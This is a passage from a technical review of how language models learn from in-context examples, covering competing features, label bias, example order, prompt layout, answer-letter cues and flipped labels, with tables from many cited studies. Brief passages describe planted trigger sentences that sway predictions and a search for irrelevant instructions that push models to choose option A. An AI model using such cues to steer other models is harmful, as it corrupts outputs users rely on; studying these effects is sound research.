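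- **Disambiguating examples:** in eight of the 16 demonstrations, length and sentiment disagree, and the label follows length.

The next table shows the average percentage-point change in h-accuracy for the intended feature. The columns for steering towards the standard task exclude sentiment, which both models already followed.

| | Standard task, base | Standard task, tuned | Competing feature, base | Competing feature, tuned |
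|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model and sometimes backfired. For example, an instruction to sort reviews by source reduced the model's use of topic from 43.9% to 22.4%. For the tuned model, an instruction was about as effective as replacing half of the demonstrations, which is useful for anyone who has a clear idea of the task but few examples.

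These averages hide enormous differences between features. Here is how often the tuned model followed the competing feature instead of sentiment, in per cent:

| Competing feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
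| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

A model's preference for one rule over another can be strong but still easy to change. The tuned model favoured sentiment over topic by more than ten to one, but three of the four changes almost completely reversed that preference.

With punctuation, by contrast, the tuned model still followed sentiment on 98.0% of the test items, even though punctuation explained all 16 labels in the disambiguating examples and sentiment explained only eight, no better than chance. It was therefore not choosing the rule that best fit the examples. The base model adapted somewhat better, following punctuation on 26.9% of the test items and length on 64.8%, so the tuned model was worse at learning these unusual rules from examples.

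The 49.5% with explanations is about what a model would score by giving every review the same label, so it may not be a partial success. Si and colleagues suggest that some features, such as word overlap, are harder for models to recognise. When they tried to steer the tuned model from entailment to word overlap, the most effective change raised its use of overlap only from 39.2% to 51.9%.

The results suggest that ability matters for toxicity too. Neither model clearly favored either feature at the start. With explanations, the tuned model followed the competing features on 86.5% of items when those were the target, but it followed toxicity on only 60.6% when toxicity was the target. It seems to have had trouble reproducing the toxicity labels, so its even score at the start may not mean that it had no preference.

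In the label-word test, Si and colleagues often added a short question such as "Length?" before the label, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the label words. In one case they used "Question word?" with the labels "be" and "do" to make the tuned model sort questions by whether they began with a form of "be" or "do". The model's use of this feature rose from 20.3% to 99.9%, whereas a full written instruction to do this lowered it to 16.5%. It's hard to see why a two-word hint should work so much better than an instruction, so it's risky to predict which change will work for a given feature.

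*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison that included people. Each sentence in the test had two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. Given two ambiguous examples and an instruction that named the relevant feature, people were almost always right. The newer instruction-tuned davinci models were nearly as accurate, while the original davinci did poorly, consistent with its weak response to instructions in Si and colleagues' tests.

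When the instruction left out the feature, people scored about 50% on most tasks, as they should. But they scored 100% when the feature was negation, so people also have strong preferences. In a separate test with up to 20 examples and no instruction, text-davinci-002 worked out the relevant feature better than the human participants did, though it fell well short of an ideal reasoner. This result is consistent with its failure with punctuation, because Tamkin and colleagues chose features with a clear meaning and deliberately left out full stops and capital letters.

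### Do models take the easiest cue?

When sentiment and final punctuation explained the examples equally well, both versions of GPT-3 followed sentiment on more than 98% of the test items. Sentiment is the harder of the two to compute, since a one-line program can check whether a review ends with an exclamation mark but can't judge sentiment. The results are therefore strong evidence against a popular view of shortcut learning, that a model takes whichever cue is easiest, if "easiest" means easiest to compute.

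There is still good evidence that models favour simple rules in more abstract tasks. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 labelled strings of five to seven binary digits. Two rules fitted the examples: copy the first digit, or take the majority of three particular digits. On queries where the rules disagreed, GPT-4's answers tended to match the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule, so it could use both. The test had only 50 prompts, but Wang and McCoy (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, also found that several models more easily learned number concepts with shorter logical descriptions.

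A learner might favour the simpler of two rules that fit the examples equally well because there are fewer rules of the simpler kind. Suppose that, before seeing any examples, the learner thinks a copying rule and a majority rule are equally likely. For strings of seven digits, there are 7 ways to copy one digit and 35 ways to choose three digits for a majority vote. Dividing each half of the probability evenly gives each copying rule a starting probability of 1/14 and each majority rule 1/70. If the examples then rule out all but one rule of each kind, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of copying.

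Deora and colleagues derive a similar penalty for complex rules for small models that they trained on artificial sequences. These models used the simple explanation when trained on both simple and complex sequences. Models trained only on complex sequences didn't switch to the simple explanation, even when it was enough. The preference for simplicity therefore came from the mix of training tasks.

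This suggests that the two sets of results can be reconciled if the model favors the rule that its training made more likely before it saw the prompt. A short description is only one thing that can make a rule likely. People rarely sort reviews by punctuation, so a model trained on their writing could reasonably start out far more confident that the rule is sentiment. That would also help explain why eight counterexamples had little effect on text-davinci-002, though nobody has measured these prior probabilities directly.

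The view that models take the easiest cue seems to fit planted triggers better, but part of the difference comes from how researchers report results. Tang and colleagues reported how much a planted sentence lowered OPT-13B's accuracy on film reviews. The model still followed sentiment on about 62% of the SST2 reviews where the trigger conflicted with it. That would count as a moderate preference for sentiment on Si and colleagues' scale, though the comparison is rough because Tang and colleagues' test reviews all came from one class. A model can therefore prefer the intended feature and still lose substantial accuracy because of the cue.

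There is probably also a real difference between the two cues. Exclamation marks occur in both good and bad reviews, so the training data contains plenty of evidence that they don't determine the label. Reviews provide no such evidence about a sentence such as "This is a shortcut.", so its strongest association with any label is the one in the prompt. Position can't be the whole explanation, since the final punctuation mark also comes at the end of the text.

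The two experiments also used different models and different numbers of demonstrations. A fair comparison would test a planted sentence and a final exclamation mark against sentiment in the same model.

Whether a model follows a cue depends as much on the competing feature as on the cue itself. Schoch and Ji found that models learn to use length, whereas GPT-3 followed sentiment far more often than length. But Schoch and Ji's main results come from two difficult sentence-pair datasets, and they compared accuracy on short and long items rather than forcing a choice between two rules. When Si and colleagues set length against entailment, models followed length far more often than when it was set against sentiment. The base model did so on 52.3% of items and the tuned model on 27.3%. Models may therefore follow even a weak cue when the intended task is hard.

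### Ambiguous examples in newer models

Si and colleagues ran their experiment in the GPT-3 era, and nobody seems to have repeated the film and restaurant test on a model from 2026. The closest later measurement comes from *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o that handle both images and text. In one task, the model learned that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. It could answer "dax", going by shape, or "fep", going by colour.

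On average the models moderately preferred shape, as people do. In this task the preference was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions. With written descriptions, the models relied more on shape when it came first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when colour came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may take the order as a hint about what matters, because people often mention the most useful feature first. A preference measured with one wording may not hold for another, and Si and colleagues used a single template for their main results.

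In another task, the models saw three objects of the same shape and colour, all with the same made-up name. They then had to decide whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour. Claude and GPT-4o never applied the name to such an object. That is a sensible answer to an ambiguous question, but a test that forces a choice between 0 and 1 can't show this behaviour.

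A single ambiguous example can also cause trouble. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights a list of products and their makers. One entry was "Hwasong-6: North Korea", a missile paired with a name that could be its maker or its country. When asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model answered with the country, "America", instead of the maker, "Dodge".

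Yang and colleagues then looked inside the model at components whose output, when translated into words, describes a task. For the intended task, naming the maker, these words included "companies". Compared with clear prompts, prompts with the ambiguous pair activated fewer of the components for makers and activated those for countries more strongly. So the model represented the competing task internally, in addition to giving an answer that happened to fit it. They call this initial evidence, but they found the same pattern in a task with lists of numbers.

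More examples don't necessarily help if they are all ambiguous in the same way. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts with two, four or eight examples on models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights. Some prompts used examples that fit several plausible rules, and others used examples that came closer to fitting only one. The clearer examples led to higher accuracy on both tasks tested, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

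## Answer frequency, answer order and layout

The cues described so far are all in the inputs, such as a review's length, its topic or a word it contains. A model can also pick up a pattern in the answers, such as alternating 1s and 0s. The order of the demonstrations and the layout of the prompt can affect its predictions too.

### Three ways to lean towards an answer

GPT-3's accuracy changed a lot from one prompt to the next. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of this variation to three kinds of label bias, mostly using a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights.

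Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the answer that occurs most often in the demonstrations. The simplest case has only one demonstration:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

"Negative" is the only answer in the prompt, so the bias favours it even though "Amazing." is obviously positive. Zhao and colleagues found that one demonstration often gave worse results than none, because the model kept repeating the demonstration's class. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, adding one demonstration lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. The bias also affects open-ended answers. In a test of factual knowledge with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

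Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. Here it works against majority-label bias:

```
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: A joy to watch. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Superb cast. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

When three positive demonstrations were followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although only half were. In the factual test, it gave the answer from the first demonstration 8.5 percentage points too often and the answer from the fourth 16.1 points too often.

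Common-token bias is a tendency to give answers that are common in the training text. It needs no demonstrations:

```
Article: Ana Duarte paints murals in Lisbon.
Category:
```

Without demonstrations, GPT-3 chose the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, where the two categories are equally common. Across all 14 categories, it tended to choose a label more often if the word was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

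Only the first two biases depend on the demonstrations. Majority-label bias is partly reasonable. If three of four examples are positive, positive reviews may be more common in general, so it makes sense to favour the positive label when a review is ambiguous. But the balance of labels shouldn't outweigh clear evidence in the review itself. If the review's wording is 20 times as likely in a negative review as in a positive one, and the starting odds are 3 to 1 in favour of positive, the odds are still 20 to 3 that the review is negative. Recency bias is harder to defend, since the order of the examples is usually arbitrary.

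A strong lean is enough to ruin a model's accuracy. If a model calls a share $q$ of a balanced test set negative, its accuracy can be at most

$$1 - \left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

With $q = 0.9$, that is 60%, however well the model can tell positive reviews from negative ones. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 could tell them apart well. With one prompt, it gave too high a probability to "Positive" on nearly every review, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 68% gave 94% accuracy with the same probabilities.

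They also measured the bias directly by replacing the query with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but after one negative and one positive demonstration, in that order, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. We can't tell from this number which bias is responsible, because "Positive" was the last answer and might also be the more common word. Their remedy, called calibration, uses this measurement to adjust the model's probabilities.

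### The same examples in a different order

If recent answers have more influence, reordering the demonstrations should change the results. Zhao and colleagues found that it does. With four demonstrations from the SST-2 film reviews, changing only their order could raise GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied such order effects across models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Their illustration has two demonstrations, which can go either way round:

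```
Review: the greatest musicians. Sentiment: positive
Review: redundant concept. Sentiment: negative
```

```
Review: redundant concept. Sentiment: negative
Review: the greatest musicians. Sentiment: positive
```

Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways. The table gives average accuracy on SST-2 and on Subj, a task that involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the results varied.

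| Model | SST-2 | Subj |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2, 0.3 billion | 61.0 ± 13.2 | 54.4 ± 7.9 |
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 74.5 ± 10.3 | 56.4 ± 9.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |

Order barely affected the largest model's results on film reviews but mattered more on Subj, so size helped only where the task had become easy. A small standard deviation can also mean that a model is guessing, as the smallest GPT-2 was on Subj. These figures pool several sets of demonstrations (five for most models and two for the largest), so some of the variation may come from the choice of examples. In a separate test on the GPT-2 models, adding demonstrations raised accuracy but left a lot of variation between orders.

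Recency bias explains only part of this. Lu and colleagues found that most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. But the label sequences that worked well for one model did not consistently work well for another, though they should have if only the last few answers mattered and both models favoured recent answers. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the smaller and larger GPT-3 was 0.05, almost zero. Accuracy still varied a lot with the order after calibration, so something besides a general lean towards one label must be involved.

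A good order is therefore something one has to find again for each model. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effect of ordering examples with the effect of choosing them, also reports that universally good orders are hard to identify. (It attributes to Zhao and colleagues the view that GPT-3 relies too much on early examples. They found the opposite.)

### When every answer is the same letter

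An extreme version of majority-label bias arises when all the demonstrations have the same answer. In a multiple-choice prompt, "always answer A" then fits as well as actually answering the questions:

```
Which is a fruit? (A) apple (B) chair
Answer: A
Which can fly? (A) sparrow (B) brick
Answer: A
Which is colder? (A) ice (B) steam
Answer: A
Which is heavier? (A) a feather (B) a car
Answer:
```

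Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, call this mistake an "A-not-B" error, after an experiment with infants. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy under box A will often keep searching there after watching someone move it to box B. To test language models, they reduced each question to two options and put the correct one first in every demonstration and second in the query. They compared these prompts with ordinary few-shot prompts, using 3 to 25 demonstrations and no written reasoning.

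These are the results with 25 demonstrations, as accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Arithmetic, ordinary | Arithmetic, all A | Common sense, ordinary | Common sense, all A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36 | 6 | 92 | 62 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28 | 24 | 92 | 90 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7 billion | 86 | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 50 | 28 | 94 | 92 |

The smaller Llama clearly followed the letter. On common-sense questions, where it otherwise got nearly all the answers right, it lost 12 points with three demonstrations and 30 with 25. No model lost more than six points on the science questions. This fits the idea that models rely on a cue when they are unsure of the answer, but the common-sense result shows that a model can also do so on questions it usually gets right.

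The paper's headline figure, a drop of 83.3%, is the relative fall in the arithmetic score from 36% to 6%, or 30 percentage points. The initial 36% is strange, since guessing between two options would give about 50%. Both Llama models scored well below 50% on ordinary arithmetic prompts, so something was probably already wrong with how they answered or how the researchers read their answers.

Han and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more susceptible. With 25 demonstrations, the small models lost an average of 20.8% of their accuracy across the four datasets, and the large ones lost 8.7%. But nearly all of the small models' loss comes from Llama. The changes for the small Qwen model roughly cancel out, and the large Qwen model did worse than the small one. The samples are also small. The paper lists 100 questions per task, but every accuracy in its results is an even number, which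 suggests that each was measured on only 50.

The comparison is also flawed. The correct answer to the query is always B in the test but not in the ordinary prompts, so a model that favours B will score higher in the test. This may be why the small Qwen model improved from 64% to 88% in arithmetic after three demonstrations that all had the answer A. Keeping the query's answer at B in both sets of prompts, and varying only the demonstrations' answers, would have avoided this problem.

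Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, ran a cleaner test with 200 computer science questions from MMLU. They rearranged the options so that all five demonstrations had the answer A, then did the same for B, C and D. As a comparison, they also shuffled the demonstrations' options at random three times. The accuracy of the smaller base models changed significantly, and the effect persisted in the larger ones. (The models in this paper have at most 8 billion weights, so "larger" is relative.)

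Accuracy understates the effect in this design. Suppose a model gives the repeated letter on a share $s$ of the questions and otherwise has accuracy $a$. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, the repeated letter is right a quarter of the time, and accuracy falls by

$$s\left(a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

With $s = 0.2$, a model that would otherwise get 65% right loses 8 points, while one that would get 30% right loses only 1. A weak model could constantly follow the repeated letter and lose little accuracy, so it would be better to count how often each model gives that letter.

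Models are also biased toward certain answer letters without such demonstrations. In a separate test on chat models, Sharma and colleagues moved the correct option of every test question to A, then to B, and so on. Accuracy depended on the letter, particularly for Llama 2 and OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. A same-letter test therefore has to be repeated with several letters; otherwise its results will mix what the model learned from the prompt with its existing bias.

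### When real examples strengthen a lean

Lopsided sets of examples are much more common than sets with only one answer, such as 25 questions with the answer A, because real data are often lopsided. Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on such data, first without examples and then with 60. Both models are now well behind the best ones.

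The task was to predict a student's score on a learning-style questionnaire from the student's conversation with a chatbot. One scale divides students into "Sensing" (preferring concrete facts) and "Intuitive" (preferring ideas). Of the 153 students, 114 were Sensing and 39 were Intuitive. The researchers drew the 60 examples at random, aiming for as even a mix as the data allowed, so Sensing students were probably still the majority of the examples.

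GPT-4o recognised 11 of the 39 Intuitive students without examples and none with 60 examples. Gemini's count fell from 5 to 4. GPT-4o's overall accuracy still rose from 70% to 73%, slightly below the 74.5% it would have scored by always answering "Sensing".

The results on the other two scales were mixed. To see how far each model leaned, one can add up all the students it assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly. This gives the following percentages:

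| Class | True share | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 60 examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 75 | 81 | 99 | 92 | 93 |
| Sequential | 64 | 86 | 88 | 92 | 82 |
| Active | 52 | 20 | 64 | 97 | 90 |

Only GPT-4o's change on Sensing is a large move towards a class the model already chose too often. In three of the six cases, the examples brought the model closer to the true share. GPT-4o also got worse at recognising "Global" students, the opposite of Sequential, correctly identifying 4 of 55, down from 13. But its lean towards Sequential hardly changed, so this was mostly a loss of accuracy.

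Majority-label bias is a natural explanation for the Sensing result. Another is that the conversations contain very little information about learning style. In that case, a model can learn little from 60 examples beyond which class is more common, and always giving that answer maximises accuracy but identifies none of the Intuitive students.

### Layout that says nothing about the answer

Layout can affect a model in two ways. In format sensitivity, every demonstration and the query have the same layout, so the layout can't indicate the answer, but changing it throughout the prompt changes the model's accuracy. In a format shortcut, the layout differs from one answer to another, and the model can use the difference as a cue.

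Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured format sensitivity on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied capital letters, spacing, separators, and the way a prompt numbers its options. Two of the possible layouts for a task might be:

```
Passage: ... || Answer: ...
```

```
PASSAGE - ...
ANSWER - ...
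```

For each task, they kept the examples and their order fixed and tried ten layouts at random. The spread is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \, m(p_i, D) - \min_i \, m(p_i, D)$$

Here $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on dataset $D$ with layout $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 points, but a few tasks had spreads of more than 70. The largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. In a separate test with 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The typical effect is fairly modest, but there's no obvious way to tell in advance which tasks will have a very large spread. Larger models, instruction tuning and more demonstrations didn't remove the problem.

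Layout can change which of two models scores higher. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would reverse the result by at least as much. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no single layout makes the comparison fair.

Newer models have the same weakness. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one demonstration from the next, such as a comma, a line break or "#". In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, this could change performance on MMLU by as much as 23% in either direction, and larger models were no more robust. The researchers could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the right character.

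Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who argue that rigid answer matching, or scoring by the probabilities of the answers, can exaggerate it. A model that writes "The answer is B" may get no credit if the program expects the reply to begin with "B", and a new layout can easily change how a reply begins. Sclar and colleagues' results partly support this argument, since the spreads were even larger when they required the start of the reply to match the expected answer. Their main results avoid this problem by checking only which valid answer has the highest probability.

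But a model scored by comparing probabilities can tell good reviews from bad ones and still score poorly because it gives one label too high a probability throughout, as the cut-off of 68% showed. If a new separator shifts the balance between the labels, accuracy will fall even though the model understands the task just as well. So some format sensitivity could be label bias.

Irrelevant text can shift this balance. Batorski and colleagues used an automated search to find instructions that have nothing to do with the task but make models choose option A. Some instructions about being first did this more effectively than the direct order "Always pick the first answer". Because the search was designed to find such prompts, the results don't show how often ordinary wording has this effect.

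### Layout that goes with the answer

A format shortcut, like a style cue, could easily arise by accident when the examples for different answers come from different sources. If only the positive examples have a space before each line break, a model can predict the answer from that space. The space would be harmless if all the examples had it.

The best-known test of this kind is the black-square test that Chua and Evans ran on reasoning models. It comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, where the marked option in the query is always wrong. Here is a shortened version with an easier final question:

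```
55 * 123 = ?
(A) 9123
(B) 6765 ■
(C) 6232
Label: (B)

(three more questions, each with ■ next to the correct option)

Which planet is the largest?
(A) Jupiter
(B) Mars ■
(C) Venus
```

The square isn't tied to a particular letter, so a model can't follow it just by favouring A or B. This avoids the main flaw of the same-letter test.

A model might choose Mars by mistake even without the square. Chua and colleagues therefore measured how often the model chose the wrong option that the cue marked, and subtracted how often it chose that option in a prompt without the cue. But the comparison prompt also lacked the demonstrations, so the difference doesn't show how much the model learned from them. The same is true of Chua and Evans's version.

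They tested GPT-3.5 with written reasoning, and Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did the same with two open models in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. For answers without reasoning, the broadest evidence is in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, by Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), but that paper describes the test incorrectly. According to its appendix, the questions in the demonstrations end with the word "squares", which is paired with a particular answer letter. In the original test, by Chua and colleagues, the symbol ■ marks the correct option, whatever its letter. Since the paper takes its test from them, its results most likely concern the symbol.

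Gupta and colleagues tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They considered questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and counted how often it stayed with the correct answer and how often it switched to the marked one. Adding up their counts over four datasets gives these switching rates, in per cent:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
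|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.2 | 65 |
| Mistral | 5 | 55 |
| OLMo 2 | 8 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 41 | 27 |

Taken at face value, the results show, as the paper concludes, that instruction tuning creates most of the susceptibility to a whole range of cues in four of the five families, with Qwen as the exception. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tang and colleagues, whose OPT base models still lost a lot of accuracy to planted words and sentences.

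The base models' low switching rates may be a result of the prompt format. All the models received prompts written for chat models, with an instruction to answer with a single letter. A base model that gave the same letter to every question would never switch, and it would appear to resist the cue whenever that letter was correct. The counts are compatible with something like this. The tuned Gemma either stayed with the correct answer or switched to the marked one on 3,021 questions, but the base version did so on only 884, so it evidently got far fewer questions right initially.

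The rates for the tuned models are also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues recorded whichever answer letter was most likely to be the next token. Some of those letters may be answers to the example questions, the problem Gupta, Zhang and Jin had with their chat models. Giving the base models an ordinary few-shot prompt, in which the next token has to be the answer to the query, would test more fairly whether tuning creates the habit.

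## Label words and rules that conflict with what the model knows

A label word such as "positive" already means something to a model before it reads any demonstrations. When the model labels a favourable review "positive", the answer can therefore come from two sources. One is the meaning of the word. The other is the mapping in the demonstrations, the pattern of which label goes with which kind of input. In an ordinary prompt both lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers keep the inputs and change the labels:

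| Review | Correct | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy to watch. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Dull and far too long. | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Superb cast. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| I walked out. | negative | positive | positive | bar |

With random labels, the demonstrations contain no mapping to learn. Unrelated labels have no useful meaning, so the model can rely only on the mapping in the demonstrations. With flipped labels, that mapping conflicts with what the label words mean.

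### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels in a prompt did surprisingly little harm. They tested six models, from a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels generally did better than prompts with no demonstrations.

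Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the inputs with sentences from unrelated text. They fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels, at least with the usual method, which compares the label words' probabilities. So a model can apparently learn from a demonstration what kind of text to expect and which answers are available, even if the answer shown is wrong.

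This result is weaker than it looks, partly because a random label in a two-class task is right half the time. Some models were also barely better than guessing on many classification datasets, so wrong labels couldn't lower their scores much. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fits a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels. The average slope across 17 datasets was about 0.31, so accuracy would fall by about 31 points if the labels went from all correct to all wrong. The slope was as high as 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. The slopes tended to be smallest on tasks that the models could hardly do at all.

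Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, point out that the effect of random labels may not show up in accuracy. Suppose random labels reduce the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60. The model still gives the right answer, but the natural logarithm of that answer's probability has fallen by 0.46. On this measure, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, and its average loss on SST-2 was 0.51. The effect also grew as the prompts got longer.

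Kossen and colleagues then asked the models to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a task they can't have seen in training. All but one did better than chance. Those models must have learned the mapping from the prompt, since they had no other way to know how the two people write.

Random labels may often do little damage because they normally leave both label words in the prompt, so both remain available as answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence for this from six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, which had to name an animal from a description. When all eight demonstrations had the answer "cat", the models were right about descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights still got 42% right when seven of the eight answers were "cat", but 0% when all eight were.

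Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense words from a set of five, such as "foo" and "vex". The four models in this test put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu presents this as a failure because the models favor the words they have seen, even though those words make no sense. But a person asked to fill in the next answer would probably also write one of the five words.

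### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divide in-context learning into two abilities. In task recognition, the model works out from the inputs and labels what the task is, and then relies on what it already knows. Which label belongs to which input makes no difference:

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

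In task learning, the model uses the pairs, so it can pick up a mapping that it has never seen.

Random labels allow only task recognition. To measure task learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the label words with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that described the task. They used 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) families.

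With random labels, even the smallest models did better than guessing, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. Performance stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer, whereas with abstract labels it rose. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the normal ones, though the largest LLaMA model did not. Performance with abstract labels improved less with model size in natural language inference than in sentiment analysis.

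These results help reconcile the earlier ones, because Min and colleagues mostly tested models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which tend to perform almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. But "task learning" may be too strong a term for what the larger models did. A model could recognise that the reviews differ in sentiment, which it already understands, and learn only that "7" stands for favourable. Pan and colleagues accept that this could be an advanced form of recognition. The private messages are better evidence of learning, since the model has to find the difference between the two writers as well as learn which label stands for each.

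Pan and colleagues also found that the model associates the digit "0" with "negative" even without demonstrations, so they assigned the abstract labels at random for each prompt. Si and colleagues used 1 for favourable film and restaurant reviews and 0 for unfavourable ones, so the digits may account for some of GPT-3's tendency to label by sentiment rather than topic.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the two abilities during training and found that they compete. In-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger.

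### Flipped and unrelated labels

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to go against the meaning of the label words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five model families on them, with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test items per dataset. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations should score below 50%.

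When all labels were flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31%. The smaller models mostly stayed at or above 50%, as did every GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion weights.

If a model has accuracy $a$ with correct labels and reverses a share $s$ of its answers when the labels are flipped, its new accuracy is

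$$(1-s)\,a + s\,(1-a) = a - s\,(2a-1)$$

For text-davinci-002 this gives $s \approx 0.84$, so the model followed the flipped labels on about five in six items. When $s$ is one half, accuracy is 50% whatever $a$ is, but a model that gives every item the same label would also score 50%, as with h-accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, an entailment task, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

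Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" (by 9.6 points at the smallest size), but the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, couldn't follow flipped labels beyond chance level. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens the model's use of both the label words' meaning and the mapping shown in the examples, but strengthens its use of meaning more. This can't be true of all instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels very well.

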